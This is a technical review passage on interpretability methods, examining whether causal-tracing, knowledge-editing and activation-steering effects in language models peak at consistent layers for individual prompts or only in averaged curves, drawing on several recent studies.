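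Wording can have a large effect. Wu and colleagues identified the most important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1000 prompts that test subject-verb agreement. The prompt templates fell into two groups. Prompts within a group relied on many of the same connections, while prompts from different groups shared almost none.

Méloux and colleagues found less sensitivity to wording. Runs with paraphrased prompts shared 80% of the connections found by either run, compared with 56% for runs that resampled the original prompts. But the team compared connections selected from whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

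Neither result shows that peak layers move, because two sets of connections can lie in the same layers. Different connections don't necessarily mean different mechanisms, either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that discovery methods can return structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation.

A design with several wordings of each fact, and several donors for each wording, can keep these effects apart:

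Var(L) = variance between facts + variance between wordings of a fact + variance between donors

The split makes sense only if the wordings are comparable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to measure the same thing, which means keeping the task, the inserted content and the answer format fixed. Turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a yes-or-no question would break that rule. The donor repeats are the relevant evidence for whether an individual prompt's curve is broad.

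### When the peak layer is unstable

Finding the exact peak can take far more repeats than finding its approximate location. Suppose the difference between two layers has a standard deviation of 0.4 across repeats. If the true difference is 0.1, as it might be for adjacent layers, it takes 64 repeats for that difference to be twice the standard error. If the true difference is 0.8, a handful is enough.

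A real plateau would also produce an unstable peak. *BLADE* (2026) took a method that selects four layers and ran it ten times on each of two Qwen3 models. The runs had few layers in common, but the classifiers that read those layers performed almost equally well. The paper suggests that the information may be redundant across depth.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a way to report uncertainty about which candidate is best. The method keeps every candidate whose score is within 2r of the highest, and chooses r so that the set contains the true best with a stated probability. For 32 layers with equal standard errors and a probability of 95%, the cutoff can be as much as 6.3 standard errors below the highest score when the layers' scores are close together, and it approaches 3.9 when one layer scores far above the rest. In the flat example, the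 set would usually include all 32 layers. If some layer belongs to nearly every prompt's set, the data are compatible with a shared peak.

The centre of mass is a steadier summary than the peak:

c_i = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s̄_i(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ s̄_i(ℓ)

The centre of mass uses the whole curve, so a small change at one layer barely moves it. But it doesn't show how wide the curve is or how many peaks it has. Two equal peaks at layers 8 and 24, for example, have their centre at 16. A weak background also shifts the centre towards the middle of the model, so a peak of 1 at layer 8 of 32, with 0.02 at every other layer, has its centre at 11.4. Negative effects can put the centre outside the model's range of layers, and setting them to zero turns noise around zero into a positive background. Subtracting a baseline measured elsewhere helps with both problems.

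The other option is a band, which is all the layers above a threshold. It shows the extent of the effect and any gaps, but it hides differences inside the band and depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a share of the curve's own maximum, an inflated maximum makes the threshold too high. In the flat example, 75% of the maximum is about 0.46, and only about five of the 32 layers exceed it, so a perfectly flat curve appears to have a few scattered sites. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, as does choosing the band on half A and comparing the layers inside and outside it on half B.

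### Bands and peaks in derailed chains of thought

*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) applied a version of this last check to maths problems that language models solve with a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the answer. Tai led two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to wrong answers by adding wrongly answered examples, a misleading puzzle or a user's confident but false claim, and kept only problems that a model solved normally but got wrong after the addition. While the model generated its first token, Tai replaced the state at one layer with the same layer's state from the normal run, then checked whether the final answer was right again.

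The sweep covered every other layer and the last one, with 19 to 30 problems for each of the six combinations of model and distraction. In three of the six, recovery clearly depended on the layer. For these three, Tai split the problems in half at random 5,000 times. Each time, Tai took the layers with at least 30% recovery in one half as a band and tested it on the other half. Recovery was on average 18 to 45 percentage points higher inside the band than outside it. The two halves had the same best layer in only 0 to 49% of the splits.

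Tai concludes that bands are the stable quantity to estimate. That seems right, but splitting the same 30 problems into halves exaggerates the disagreement between peaks, because a layer that does unusually well in one half does worse in the other. A layer that beats its rival by a single problem overall can't be ahead in both halves. The combination with 0% agreement may therefore have two layers that are nearly tied. The same dependence probably makes the bands' held-out advantage look smaller than it is.

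Recovery at a chosen layer also fell on new data. For the puzzles in Qwen2.5-7B, recovery at layer 26 was 60% on the 30 problems used to choose it, 47% in a rerun with 100 problems, and 40% on a set of 100 that excluded the original 30. With 30 problems the standard error is about 9 points, so a fall of this size is unsurprising for a layer chosen because it scored best of 15. When Tai stored the model's weights at higher precision, the best layer became layer 20, with 47% recovery, compared with 40% at layers 22 and 27.

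In the set of 100, replacing the state with random numbers of matched size recovered 42% of the problems, slightly more than the state from the normal run did. At that layer, the patch may have disrupted the wrong answer rather than supplied the right one.

The study doesn't show whether individual problems have broad curves. The models always chose their most probable next token, and each problem was swept only once. Splitting the problems tests whether the averaged curve would look similar on new problems, but scattered peaks could pass that test as easily as broad curves. The area test can't settle the question either, since problems in the higher-precision sweep recovered at an average of only 2.9 of the ten layers tested. Repeats would have been feasible because states taken from other problems also worked as donors, recovering 43% of the original 30 problems at layer 26.

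## What per-prompt sweeps of factual recall have found

In 2023, Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time and counted how many peaked at each of the model's 28 layers. Averaged traces had pointed to the early and middle MLPs, and two leading editing methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, changed weights between layers 4 and 9. But many facts peaked outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The researchers also edited each fact at several layers and found that its trace was almost no help in predicting where the edit would work.

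The first of these results is about how much peaks vary between facts, and the second is about whether a peak is a good place to intervene. Later work supports the second fairly well, but it is less clear how much of the variation is real.

### How much the peaks really moved

Hase and colleagues computed each fact's curve by running causal tracing on MLP outputs in five-layer windows and keeping the largest effect at any token. Some of the spread in peak layers may come from this procedure, because one fact may have its largest effect at the subject's name and another at the end of the prompt. Their peak layers can then be far apart even if the model processes the name at the same depth for both facts.

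The windows also moved the peaks, because a window centred near either end of the model restores fewer layers. A ten-layer window centred at layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, while one centred at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, so facts that depend on the first few layers tend to peak at layer 5. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, these peaks shifted towards layer 1, and a similar group near the other end shifted from layer 24 towards layer 28. They gave no standard errors for individual peaks, so some of the spread is probably noise as well.

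They also looked for facts with narrow curves. A curve counted as concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the maximum effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts passed, but this is not a good estimate of how many facts have narrow peaks, because the five-layer window makes the test too strict. The window spreads a single-layer site over five layers, the peak and four others, so even a fact with such a site would fail.

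### Edits that work far from the peak

The editing comparison used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers, and scored each edit by the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and the tracing effect at that layer explained 1.6% on its own. Together they explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

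ROME worked almost equally well at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, where the prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply an average score of about zero. This one failure accounts for nearly all the variance between layers, so the 94.7% does not mean that an editor must choose the layer carefully. The failure is expected because ROME changes what an MLP writes at the subject's last token, and no attention follows the last layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

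Scores at the other eight layers were so close to the ceiling that they left little variation for tracing to predict. Even so, tracing explained only about 2% of the variance that the choice of layer didn't explain. The result was similar when the researchers scored edits on paraphrased prompts, where scores had more room to vary. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Restricting the main comparison to the 74 concentrated facts made no real difference, so diffuse storage can't explain the mismatch.

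Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer even with noise on the subject's name. The tracing effect added the most to the variance explained in this version, but only about 3 points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others, and propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

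Information in transit may be enough to explain the wide range of layers at which edits work. An edit can work at any layer before attention last reads the subject's token, whether or not the model would normally retrieve the fact at that layer.

### Prompt types that peak at different depths

If peak layers differ for a reason, similar prompts should have similar peaks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, provide the clearest evidence of this. They collected 200 rules from mathematics and physics and wrote each one in three forms. For the geometric mean, for example, the formula prompt asks for an expression in a and b, the description prompt asks for a definition in words, and the instance prompt asks for the mean of two given numbers. They then traced the forms separately in four models. At the last token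 of the rule's name, the averaged curves peaked at these layers:

| | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7–9 | 15–16 |

An average over all three forms in GPT-J would mix peaks about 11 layers apart. The pattern holds in all four models, which makes noise an unlikely explanation. But the figures come from group averages, so they don't show how much individual rules vary within a form. The 1,000 prompts for each form are also just five copies each of 200 prompts, so a standard error that treated the copies as independent would be about 2.2 times too small.

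Word order may explain part of the difference. In a left-to-right model, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The dataset's example instance begins "Given the numbers 16 and 9, their geometric mean", so the model has already processed the numbers by the word "mean" and can start calculating. In the formula prompt for the same rule, a and b come after the rule's name. If the other tracing prompts follow the same order, the later peak may reflect where the name appears in the sentence rather than a different way of storing worked examples. Moving the numbers to the end of the instance prompts would test this.

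Wang and colleagues also used the traces to choose where to edit. They compared editing all three forms in one fixed block of layers with editing formulas and descriptions in early layers and instances in middle layers. The second approach raised the share of cases in which the model applied the new rule correctly to numbers from 50.6% to 63.9% in Qwen2-7B and from 35.5% to 40.4% in Llama-3-8B. The comparison included only one fixed block, so it does not clearly contradict the 2023 result. Editing instances in the middle layers could help for reasons unrelated to the traces. A sweep over other layer ranges would show whether the traced ones are best.

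An informal replication of causal tracing, with about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL, found a similar difference between memorised text and recalled facts. The experimenter corrupted one token and restored whole states, first at that token and then at the end of the prompt. For memorised strings such as web addresses and the digits of pi, the effect moved from the corrupted token to the final one around layers 7 to 13. This happened around layers 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and around layers 25 to 35 for facts such as the capital of Wales. Averaged over these prompts, the curve at the corrupted token would decline gradually over more than 20 layers, even if each prompt's own curve dropped suddenly. But the factual prompts also tended to be longer and harder for the model, and a few spot checks are not enough to rule out those differences as the cause of the later shift.

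Confidence seems to matter less for the location of the peak. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, divided the facts that each of four models could recall into three groups by the probability of the right answer on the clean prompt. All three groups peaked in the same region, the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. The peak was higher in the most confident group than in the least confident one (86% versus 73% recovery in Llama-3-8B, for example). These are also group averages, so individual facts may peak elsewhere.

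### Rewording a single fact

Differences between types of prompt don't show that each fact has its own layer. If each fact did, its peak should stay in roughly the same place when the wording changes. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, and demonstrates it on several wordings of two facts in GPT-2 XL.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
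|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

The traced layer has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4 across the three Eiffel Tower prompts, and a mean of 15.3 and a standard deviation of 2.3 across the three Space Needle prompts. Rewording a prompt therefore moves the traced layer more than switching facts does, and these six prompts provide no evidence that the layer differs between the two facts.

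These are single cases without error estimates, so they can't show that rewording moves the peak. Benz and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require more work, and that the traces tended to converge on a similar region. They conclude only that causal tracing may be unsuitable for finding a fact's exact layer.

The wordings also differ in how much they narrow the possible answers. "The city of" nearly forces the model to name a city, while "the most iconic structure in" could continue with a country. For one of the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten words closest to the model's internal state at layer 3, probably because "downtown" alone suggests it. A prompt like that tests partly whether the model knows where the Space Needle is and partly which word usually follows "downtown".

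### One editing layer for every fact

If every fact had its own narrow best layer, editing all of them at the same layer would work much worse than editing each at its own. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured this difference by editing every fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. They compared the score at each fact's best layer with the score at the single layer that worked best on average. The score is the percentage of tokens in the new answer that the edited model predicts correctly when given the preceding tokens. The table gives the results for four of their five datasets.

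| Dataset | Model | Each fact's best layer | One fixed layer | Which layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSRE | GPT-2 XL | 100.00 | 99.93 | 19 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 96.91 | 96.67 | 10 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 99.97 | 97.63 | 18 |
| WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | 88.97 | 82.56 | 19 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 100.00 | 99.12 | 13 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 92.96 | 85.38 | 13 |
| WikiRecent | GPT-2 XL | 99.74 | 98.87 | 17 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 98.97 | 97.92 | 19 |
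| | Gemma3-12B | 99.91 | 97.89 | 19 |
| Counterfact | GPT-2 XL | 100.00 | 98.71 | 18 |
| | LLaMA2-7B | 100.00 | 99.95 | 4 |
| | Gemma3-12B | 100.00 | 100.00 | 35 |

On the fifth dataset, WikiCounterfact, the fixed layer scored 95.4% in GPT-2 XL, 99.2% in LLaMA2-7B and 94.2% in Gemma3-12B. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, although the paper's text gives the number as five. The size of the gap is more informative than the test, because a fact's best layer can't score below the fixed layer, so the first column is always at least as high as the second. In ten of the 12 rows above, the gap is less than 2.5 percentage points.

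The first column is the mean of the single-prompt maxima, and the second is the maximum of the mean. Outside WikiBio, the second is always at least 97% of the first. Narrow peaks at scattered depths would make the second much smaller, so they can't explain these editing curves. Either broad curves that overlap at the fixed layer or narrow curves that all peak there would explain them.

Other results in the paper support broad curves. Datta and colleagues also tried three randomly chosen layers on ZSRE, and the average score was 85% in GPT-2 XL, 96% in LLaMA2-7B and 82% in Gemma3-12B. For LLaMA2-7B, that average was only about one point below the score from using each fact's own best layer. On Counterfact, the best layer in Gemma3-12B was layer 35 at 100%, but layer 8 scored 99.4%.

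Scores this close to the ceiling produce many ties. A two-token answer can only score 0, 50 or 100%, so a fact may reach 100% at dozens of layers, and calling one of them its best layer is arbitrary. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that several layers can tie for best even over a whole dataset. Near-perfect scores at one layer therefore mean that the layer is inside the range where edits work for nearly every fact, not that the model stores all the facts there.

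The main exception is WikiBio, where the fixed layer scored 6.4 points lower than the best layer for each edit in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 points lower in Gemma3-12B, but less than one point lower in LLaMA2-7B. WikiBio edits insert long statements into biographies, so their scores can take many more values and fewer layers tie. This could reveal real differences between facts that are hidden by the ceiling on scores in the other datasets. But choosing the best of 48 layers with the same edit used to score it also inflates the gap. If all 48 layers were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best one would still appear to beat a fixed layer by 6 or 7 points. Choosing the layer on one wording of an edit and scoring it on another would give a fairer estimate.

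Choosing the wrong fixed layer was a more serious problem. On WikiBio, the layer chosen by averaging causal traces scored 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3-12B, about 14 and 17 points below the best fixed layer. Those losses are more than twice the loss from using one layer for every fact. A layer chosen on another dataset usually worked well, with an average loss of 1.8 points. An exception was WikiBio in Gemma3-12B, where the layer chosen on Counterfact scored 68.1%, compared with 85.2% for the layer chosen on a small sample of WikiBio itself.

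The best layer to edit also depends on how the edit is judged. For ZSRE in Gemma3-12B, layer 18 was best for the exact prompt, layer 40 for a paraphrase, and layer 11 for leaving unrelated facts unchanged. Datta and colleagues chose each fact's best layer using only the exact prompt, so their table can't show whether one layer for all facts would do equally well on paraphrases.

These results don't contradict the spread of peaks in GPT-J, which came from restoring states rather than changing weights. A sweep of actual edits on a sample of similar facts is a better guide for choosing an editing layer than a trace.

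### Broader editing than tracing suggests

Park and Jo compared tracing and editing in masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps rather than writing from left to right. Each token can draw on the text after it as well as before it. The main experiments used two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and paired each with a conventional model of similar size.

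They swept a four-layer editing window through each model and compared its success rate with the averaged trace at the same layers. In LLaDA the two curves had nearly the same shape, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because the tracing effect fell after the early and middle layers while edits continued to work over a much broader range. A bad trace is unlikely to be the reason, since two other localisation methods, one based on gradients and one on removing MLP outputs, both had a correlation of 0.98 with the trace in Dream. So a trace can match the editing curve closely in one model and poorly in another, and you can't tell from the trace alone which to expect.

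In a smaller experiment, Park and Jo edited 100 facts in LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer appeared in the model's output. The success rate was 89% with the window at layers 0 to 3, 95% at layers 4 to 7 and 94% at layers 8 to 11. That makes 22 failures in total, so even if no fact failed twice, at least 78 of the 100 facts were edited successfully in all three windows, which have no layers in common. For most facts, then, edits work across a broad range of layers, and scattered peaks can't account for the plateau in the average.

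The same paper draws a weaker conclusion about recall. The averaged traces had lower peaks in the diffusion models than in their conventional partners. For example, among facts where the clean probability of the right answer was between 0.5 and 0.6, peak recovery was 19% in LLaDA and 76% in Llama-3-8B. Park and Jo conclude that recall in diffusion models is "genuinely spread across more layers and positions". Matching the facts by confidence rules out differences in confidence as the explanation, but an average would also have a lower peak if individual facts had narrow peaks at different layers, or if restoring a state recovered less of the answer everywhere. The agreement between the three localisation methods doesn't rule out either possibility, because they were also compared as averages. It would be more useful to find the maximum recovery for each fact and average those values. A mean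 close to 76% in LLaDA would suggest scattered peaks, and one close to 19% would suggest weak recovery in individual facts.

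## What per-prompt sweeps of steering and skill composition have found

In Datta and colleagues' editing experiments, one shared layer usually did nearly as well as a separate layer for each fact. But two steering studies that recorded each prompt's response at every layer found that the best layer varies, and that choosing it separately for each prompt would make steering much stronger. The variation doesn't necessarily mean that models process a behaviour at different depths in different prompts, because in the one study that tested this, most of the gain came from whether the intended answer was Yes or No.

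### A model whose inputs need different layers

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee begin with a tiny constructed model. It has four input tokens and represents each as two numbers, a and b. Layer 1 holds the token's numbers, layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero, and layer 3 turns the result into logits. A behaviour score rises steadily with a, but as b grows from zero, the score falls, stays flat while b is between 4 and 12, then rises again.

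The steering vector at each layer is the average difference between tokens that show the behaviour (1 and 2) and tokens that don't (3 and 4). It adds 1 to a at both layers, but it lowers b by 6 at layer 1 and raises it by 4 at layer 2. Tokens 1 and 3 start with a negative b, which layer 2 sets to zero anyway, so steering them at layer 1 only raises a. Steering them at layer 2 moves b from 0 to 4, where the score is lowest. Tokens 2 and 4 start with b at 16. Steering them at layer 1 lowers b to 10, where the score is low and flat, and steering them at layer 2 raises it to 20, where the score is higher.

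| | No steering | Steering at layer 1 | Steering at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Token 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Token 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

An averaged sweep would select layer 2, where steering makes the score worse for half the tokens. Choosing the better layer for each token would raise the mean to 3.5.

The example proves that the best layer can differ between inputs, but not that this is common. It also depends on the behaviour score being nonlinear in the logits. Gadgil and colleagues note that if the score were linear, layer 2 would be best for every token. Their experiments on real models measure a logit difference, which is linear, so any variation in the best layer there has to come from the nonlinear layers between the steered layer and the output.

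### Best layers for 13 behaviours

Those experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers). Each of the 13 datasets contains 1000 questions about one behaviour, such as narcissism or willingness to accept a new goal. Each question has two answers, labelled (A) and (B), and only one matches the target behaviour.

The measure comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, who call it steerability. For one question and one layer, the experimenter adds the steering vector at seven strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5, and each time records m(α), the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven points. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

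steerability = Σ α · m(α) / Σ α² = Σ α · m(α) / 7

A slope of 1 means raising the strength by 1 raises the logit difference by about 1. A negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the target answer. The unsteered value m(0) drops out of the sum.

The fixed layer for each behaviour was the one with the highest mean slope. Each question's own best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Steering every question at its own best layer raised the slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

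The best layers cluster around the usual fixed layers (11 and 13 in Llama, 21 and 31 in Qwen), though only loosely in Qwen. If they were spread evenly over the whole model, they would be 8 to 9 layers from the fixed layers in Llama and 10 to 13 layers from them in Qwen. The actual distances are less than half of that in Llama and between half and two-thirds of it in Qwen.

An average distance of 3.8 layers could also come from three-quarters of the questions peaking exactly at the fixed layer and the rest peaking 15 layers away. Unusual questions do add to the apparent spread. In Llama, an average of 24 of the 32 layers were best for at least one training question, but in one dataset, where 17 layers met that criterion, four of them were best for only one question.

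### What carries over to new questions

Gadgil and colleagues chose and scored the best layers on the same questions. This would inflate the maxima if the measurements were noisy, but a slope is exact for a given question and steering vector. The 55% and 86% are therefore correct for these questions, with the layers chosen in hindsight. They may still depend on quirks of the wording or of the particular vector, in which case they would not carry over to other questions.

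To see what carries over to new questions, the researchers trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question's embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning. They tested the network on the held-out half of each dataset.

| | Slope at the fixed layer | Slope at the predicted layer | Gain from prediction | Gain from the best layer in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 55% |
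| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 86% |

The network achieved about a third of the hindsight gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. Both gains are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, so the best layers aren't random. The rest of the hindsight gain may be unpredictable, or a network trained on about 400 questions per behaviour may be too crude to predict it.

Less precise training labels worked better. In one variant, the researchers labeled each question with whichever of its three best layers was most often best across the dataset, and the slope rose to 1.538 in Llama and 1.745 in Qwen. For steering, then, a question's exact peak layer matters less than the small group of layers that work well for it.

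### How narrow the curves are

That group does seem to be small. Steering each question at its second- or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average, but steering at its fourth-best layer did not. If the reported gains refer to the mean slope, the fixed layer's slope is 65% of the hindsight maximum in Llama and 54% in Qwen, so the average response at the fourth-best layer is no higher than that. If responses across layers formed a smooth, symmetric curve with a single peak, the fourth-best layer would be two layers from the peak. A curve that drops to 65% of its maximum there would be about five layers wide at half its height, and one that drops to 54% would be about four.

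This is evidence against broad single-prompt curves, but a ranking doesn't show where the layers are. A question's four best layers might be 9, 14, 15 and 22, which would make its curve jagged rather than narrow. The peaks could also move if the steering vector changed slightly. Gadgil and colleagues report no repeated measurements that would test this. An experimenter could easily do so by computing two steering vectors from separate halves of the training questions, sweeping the same test questions with each, and checking whether each question's peaks fall at the same layers.

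### How the answer can move the peak

The form of the answer could also explain some of the differences between peaks. Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets steering worked better when the target answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though they had balanced the letters in the training data. Many datasets had a similar bias towards Yes or No. In some datasets, these biases explained much of the variation between questions.

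They measured this bias at one layer per model. Suppose it changes with depth:

s_i(ℓ) = c(ℓ) + z_i · b(ℓ)

Here c(ℓ) is the effect on the behaviour itself, b(ℓ) is the bias, and z_i is +1 if the target answer is A and −1 if it is B. When A and B are the target equally often, the bias cancels and the averaged curve is c(ℓ).

For example, let c be 1 at every layer from 10 to 20, and let b fall evenly from +1 at layer 10 to −1 at layer 20. The averaged curve is a plateau at 1. Questions with the target answer A all peak at layer 10 and those with B at layer 20, both with an effect of 2. Choosing the layer for each question would double the effect, and every peak is five layers from the middle of the plateau. But the effect on the behaviour, c, is the same at all of these layers, and only the push towards a letter, b, changes with depth.

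Gadgil and colleagues don't compare the best layers of A questions and B questions, either in the main text or in the appendices. Letters can't explain all of their results, though, because predicted layers also helped in a dataset of open-ended answers about safety. The slope rose from 5.04 to 5.98 in Qwen and from −0.05 to 0.86 in Llama. (For a second open-ended dataset, on truthfulness, they print the same pair of scores for both models, which may be a copying error.)

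In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested the effect of the answer much more directly. They used Yes-or-No questions about six personality traits and steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3 and Aya, at three of their 32 layers at once. They tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers on every question.

They then compared four ways of choosing the layers. The simplest used the same set for every question. The second used one set for questions where a classifier predicted that the target answer was Yes and another where it predicted No. The third used a network trained to rank the layers for each question, and the fourth used each question's best set, found in hindsight. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the target answer over the six traits, in percentage points, excluding questions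 where that probability was already at least 99%.

| | Llama-3-8B | Aya-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One set for every question | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two sets, chosen by the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| A predicted set for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| The best set for each question in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Using two sets instead of one closed about two-thirds of the gap to the hindsight maximum in Llama and about five-sixths in Aya. Choosing layers for each question could add at most another 2.4 points in Llama and 0.9 in Aya. These figures are averages, though, and for the trait "desire to create allies" in Llama, a single set did better than two and almost as well as the best set for each question. The Aya results are less certain because one trait had only eight usable questions.

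These results fit the example above. For every trait tested on Llama, steering at the layers with the highest average effects raised the probability of the target answer by about 10 to 19 points when that answer was Yes and lowered it when it was No. The steering vectors at those layers seem to push partly towards the trait and partly towards the word "Yes".

Nelwan and Wicaksono also compared each question's own best set with the best set of another question that had the same target answer. The question's own set did better in all twelve comparisons, which they take as evidence of layer structure specific to each input. But no other set can beat a question's own best set on that question, so only the size of the difference is informative. Two well-chosen sets came close to the hindsight maximum, which suggests that they leave little to gain.

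Near-ties were also common. Selecting the three layers with the largest individual effects worked almost as well as searching every combination, although the two methods often picked different layers. The steering vectors in the middle layers pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.65, so one layer could often replace another. This suggests broader single-prompt curves than in *Where to Steer*. Some of the difference may come from the measures used, because probability, unlike the slope, has a ceiling that makes strong layers look alike.

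### When steering backfires

Steering also pushes some prompts the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that this happened to 29 to 43% of samples across prompt types and 3 to 50% in individual datasets. All of these measurements are from layer 13 of Llama-2-7B, so they don't show whether the same samples would move the right way at other layers.

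In *Where to Steer*, steering Llama at fixed layers moved 75% of questions in the intended direction, and steering at the predicted layers moved 85%, so choosing a different layer prevented some reversals. In Qwen the share rose only from 83% to 85%, so it prevented few.

Reversals can change the shape of an averaged curve as well as its height. If steering at layer ℓ moves every prompt by the same amount u(ℓ), but in the wrong direction for a share p(ℓ) of them, then

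m(ℓ) = u(ℓ) · [1 − 2p(ℓ)]

With 29% reversed, the average is 42% of the size of the individual effects. With 43% reversed, it is only 14%.

Averaging across prompts can flatten a real peak when some prompts move in opposite directions. Suppose steering moves every prompt by 4 at layer 12 and by 0.8 at the neighbouring layers, but 40% of prompts move in the wrong direction at layer 12 and none do elsewhere. The average is 0.8 at all of these layers, so it looks like a plateau even though every prompt responds five times as strongly at layer 12.

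Reversals can also create a peak in the average. If individual effects have size 1 at every layer, but the share that are reversed falls from 50% at the edges to 10% in the middle, the average rises from 0 to 0.8 and then returns to 0. Plotting the reversed share and the mean absolute effect below the averaged curve would reveal both cases.

In the larger, 64-layer Qwen3-32B, steering at the best fixed layers gave a mean slope of only 0.229 and moved 52% of questions in the intended direction. Steering at the predicted layers gave a mean slope of 0.985 and moved 78%. Cancellation probably explains part of this difference. A reader who saw only the fixed-layer average might conclude that the model barely responds to steering.

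Even at the best layer in a sweep, steering can move most samples the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) lists the best layer for four tasks in each of three models, and the share of samples that moved the wrong way at that layer. The share was at least 50% in six of the twelve cases. For refusal in Qwen it was 71%, so subtracting the vector would probably have worked for more samples than adding it.

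Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests several reasons why steering fails on individual samples. The vector may contain features besides the target behaviour, the strength needed may differ between samples, or the behaviour's direction may depend on context. If steering was too strong for a prompt, reducing the strength at the same layer should restore the intended effect, but if the direction is wrong for that prompt, changing the strength won't help.

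### A band test that missed its threshold by one point

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of how models combine skills, shows how much an average can depend on a cutoff. It used blocks of 20 learned vectors, with each block trained to make a model perform one operation on a record, such as swapping a name or doubling a total. A block placed alone before a record nearly always worked. When two blocks came before the same record, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate on the later edit fell from 99.5% to 9.7%.

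Preventing every later position from attending to the earlier block, at all layers, raised the rate by 89.3 points. The researchers then blocked this attention in one third of the layers at a time. They called the result "localised" if blocking one third recovered at least half of the full gain and blocking each of the others recovered less than a quarter. If no third reached half, they called it "distributed".

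| | First third | Second third | Last third | All layers | Half of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 43.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 89.3 | 44.7 |

The researchers labelled the 7B model "distributed" because its first third fell one point short of the definition of "localised", even though that third accounts for 90% of the sum of the three gains. They used a narrower form of blocking on the 0.5B model, which clearly met the definition, with 39.4 of 44.2 points in the first third.

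The 7B average combines 18 units, one for each of six later skills in three training runs. Nine units were localised in the first third, eight had no third that reached half, and one met neither definition. The average for the first third would be about 44.7 points, close to the real figure, if nine units recovered the full 89.3 points there and the other nine recovered nothing, or if every unit recovered half. Based on the counts, the units do seem to differ, which can't be seen from the single label.

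However, each unit is an average over three partner skills and 300 records, not a single prompt, so a distributed unit could contain some records that recover with the first third blocked and others that recover with the second third blocked.

Such a mixture can't be the whole explanation. If every record needed blocking in just one third of the layers, the three gains would add up to at least the full gain, but they add up to only 48.5 points. The other 41 points must come from records that recovered only when the blocking covered more than one third, assuming that blocking a single third rarely spoiled an edit that already worked. So for about two-fifths of the runs, the breadth is present within individual prompts. This may be because the model can read the earlier block in several parts of the network, so closing off one part isn't enough. The researchers warn that their labels describe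 how the model responds to blocking, which may differ from where the original failure begins.

### One layer, a layer per prompt, or several

For steering, a fixed layer is a reasonable starting point if few prompts reverse. In *Where to Steer*, a fixed layer achieved more than half of the hindsight maximum in both main models. If many prompts reverse, the next step is to group them by something simple known in advance, such as the expected answer, and choose a fixed layer for each group. In most of Nelwan and Wicaksono's comparisons, two sets of layers did at least as well as a separate prediction for each question.

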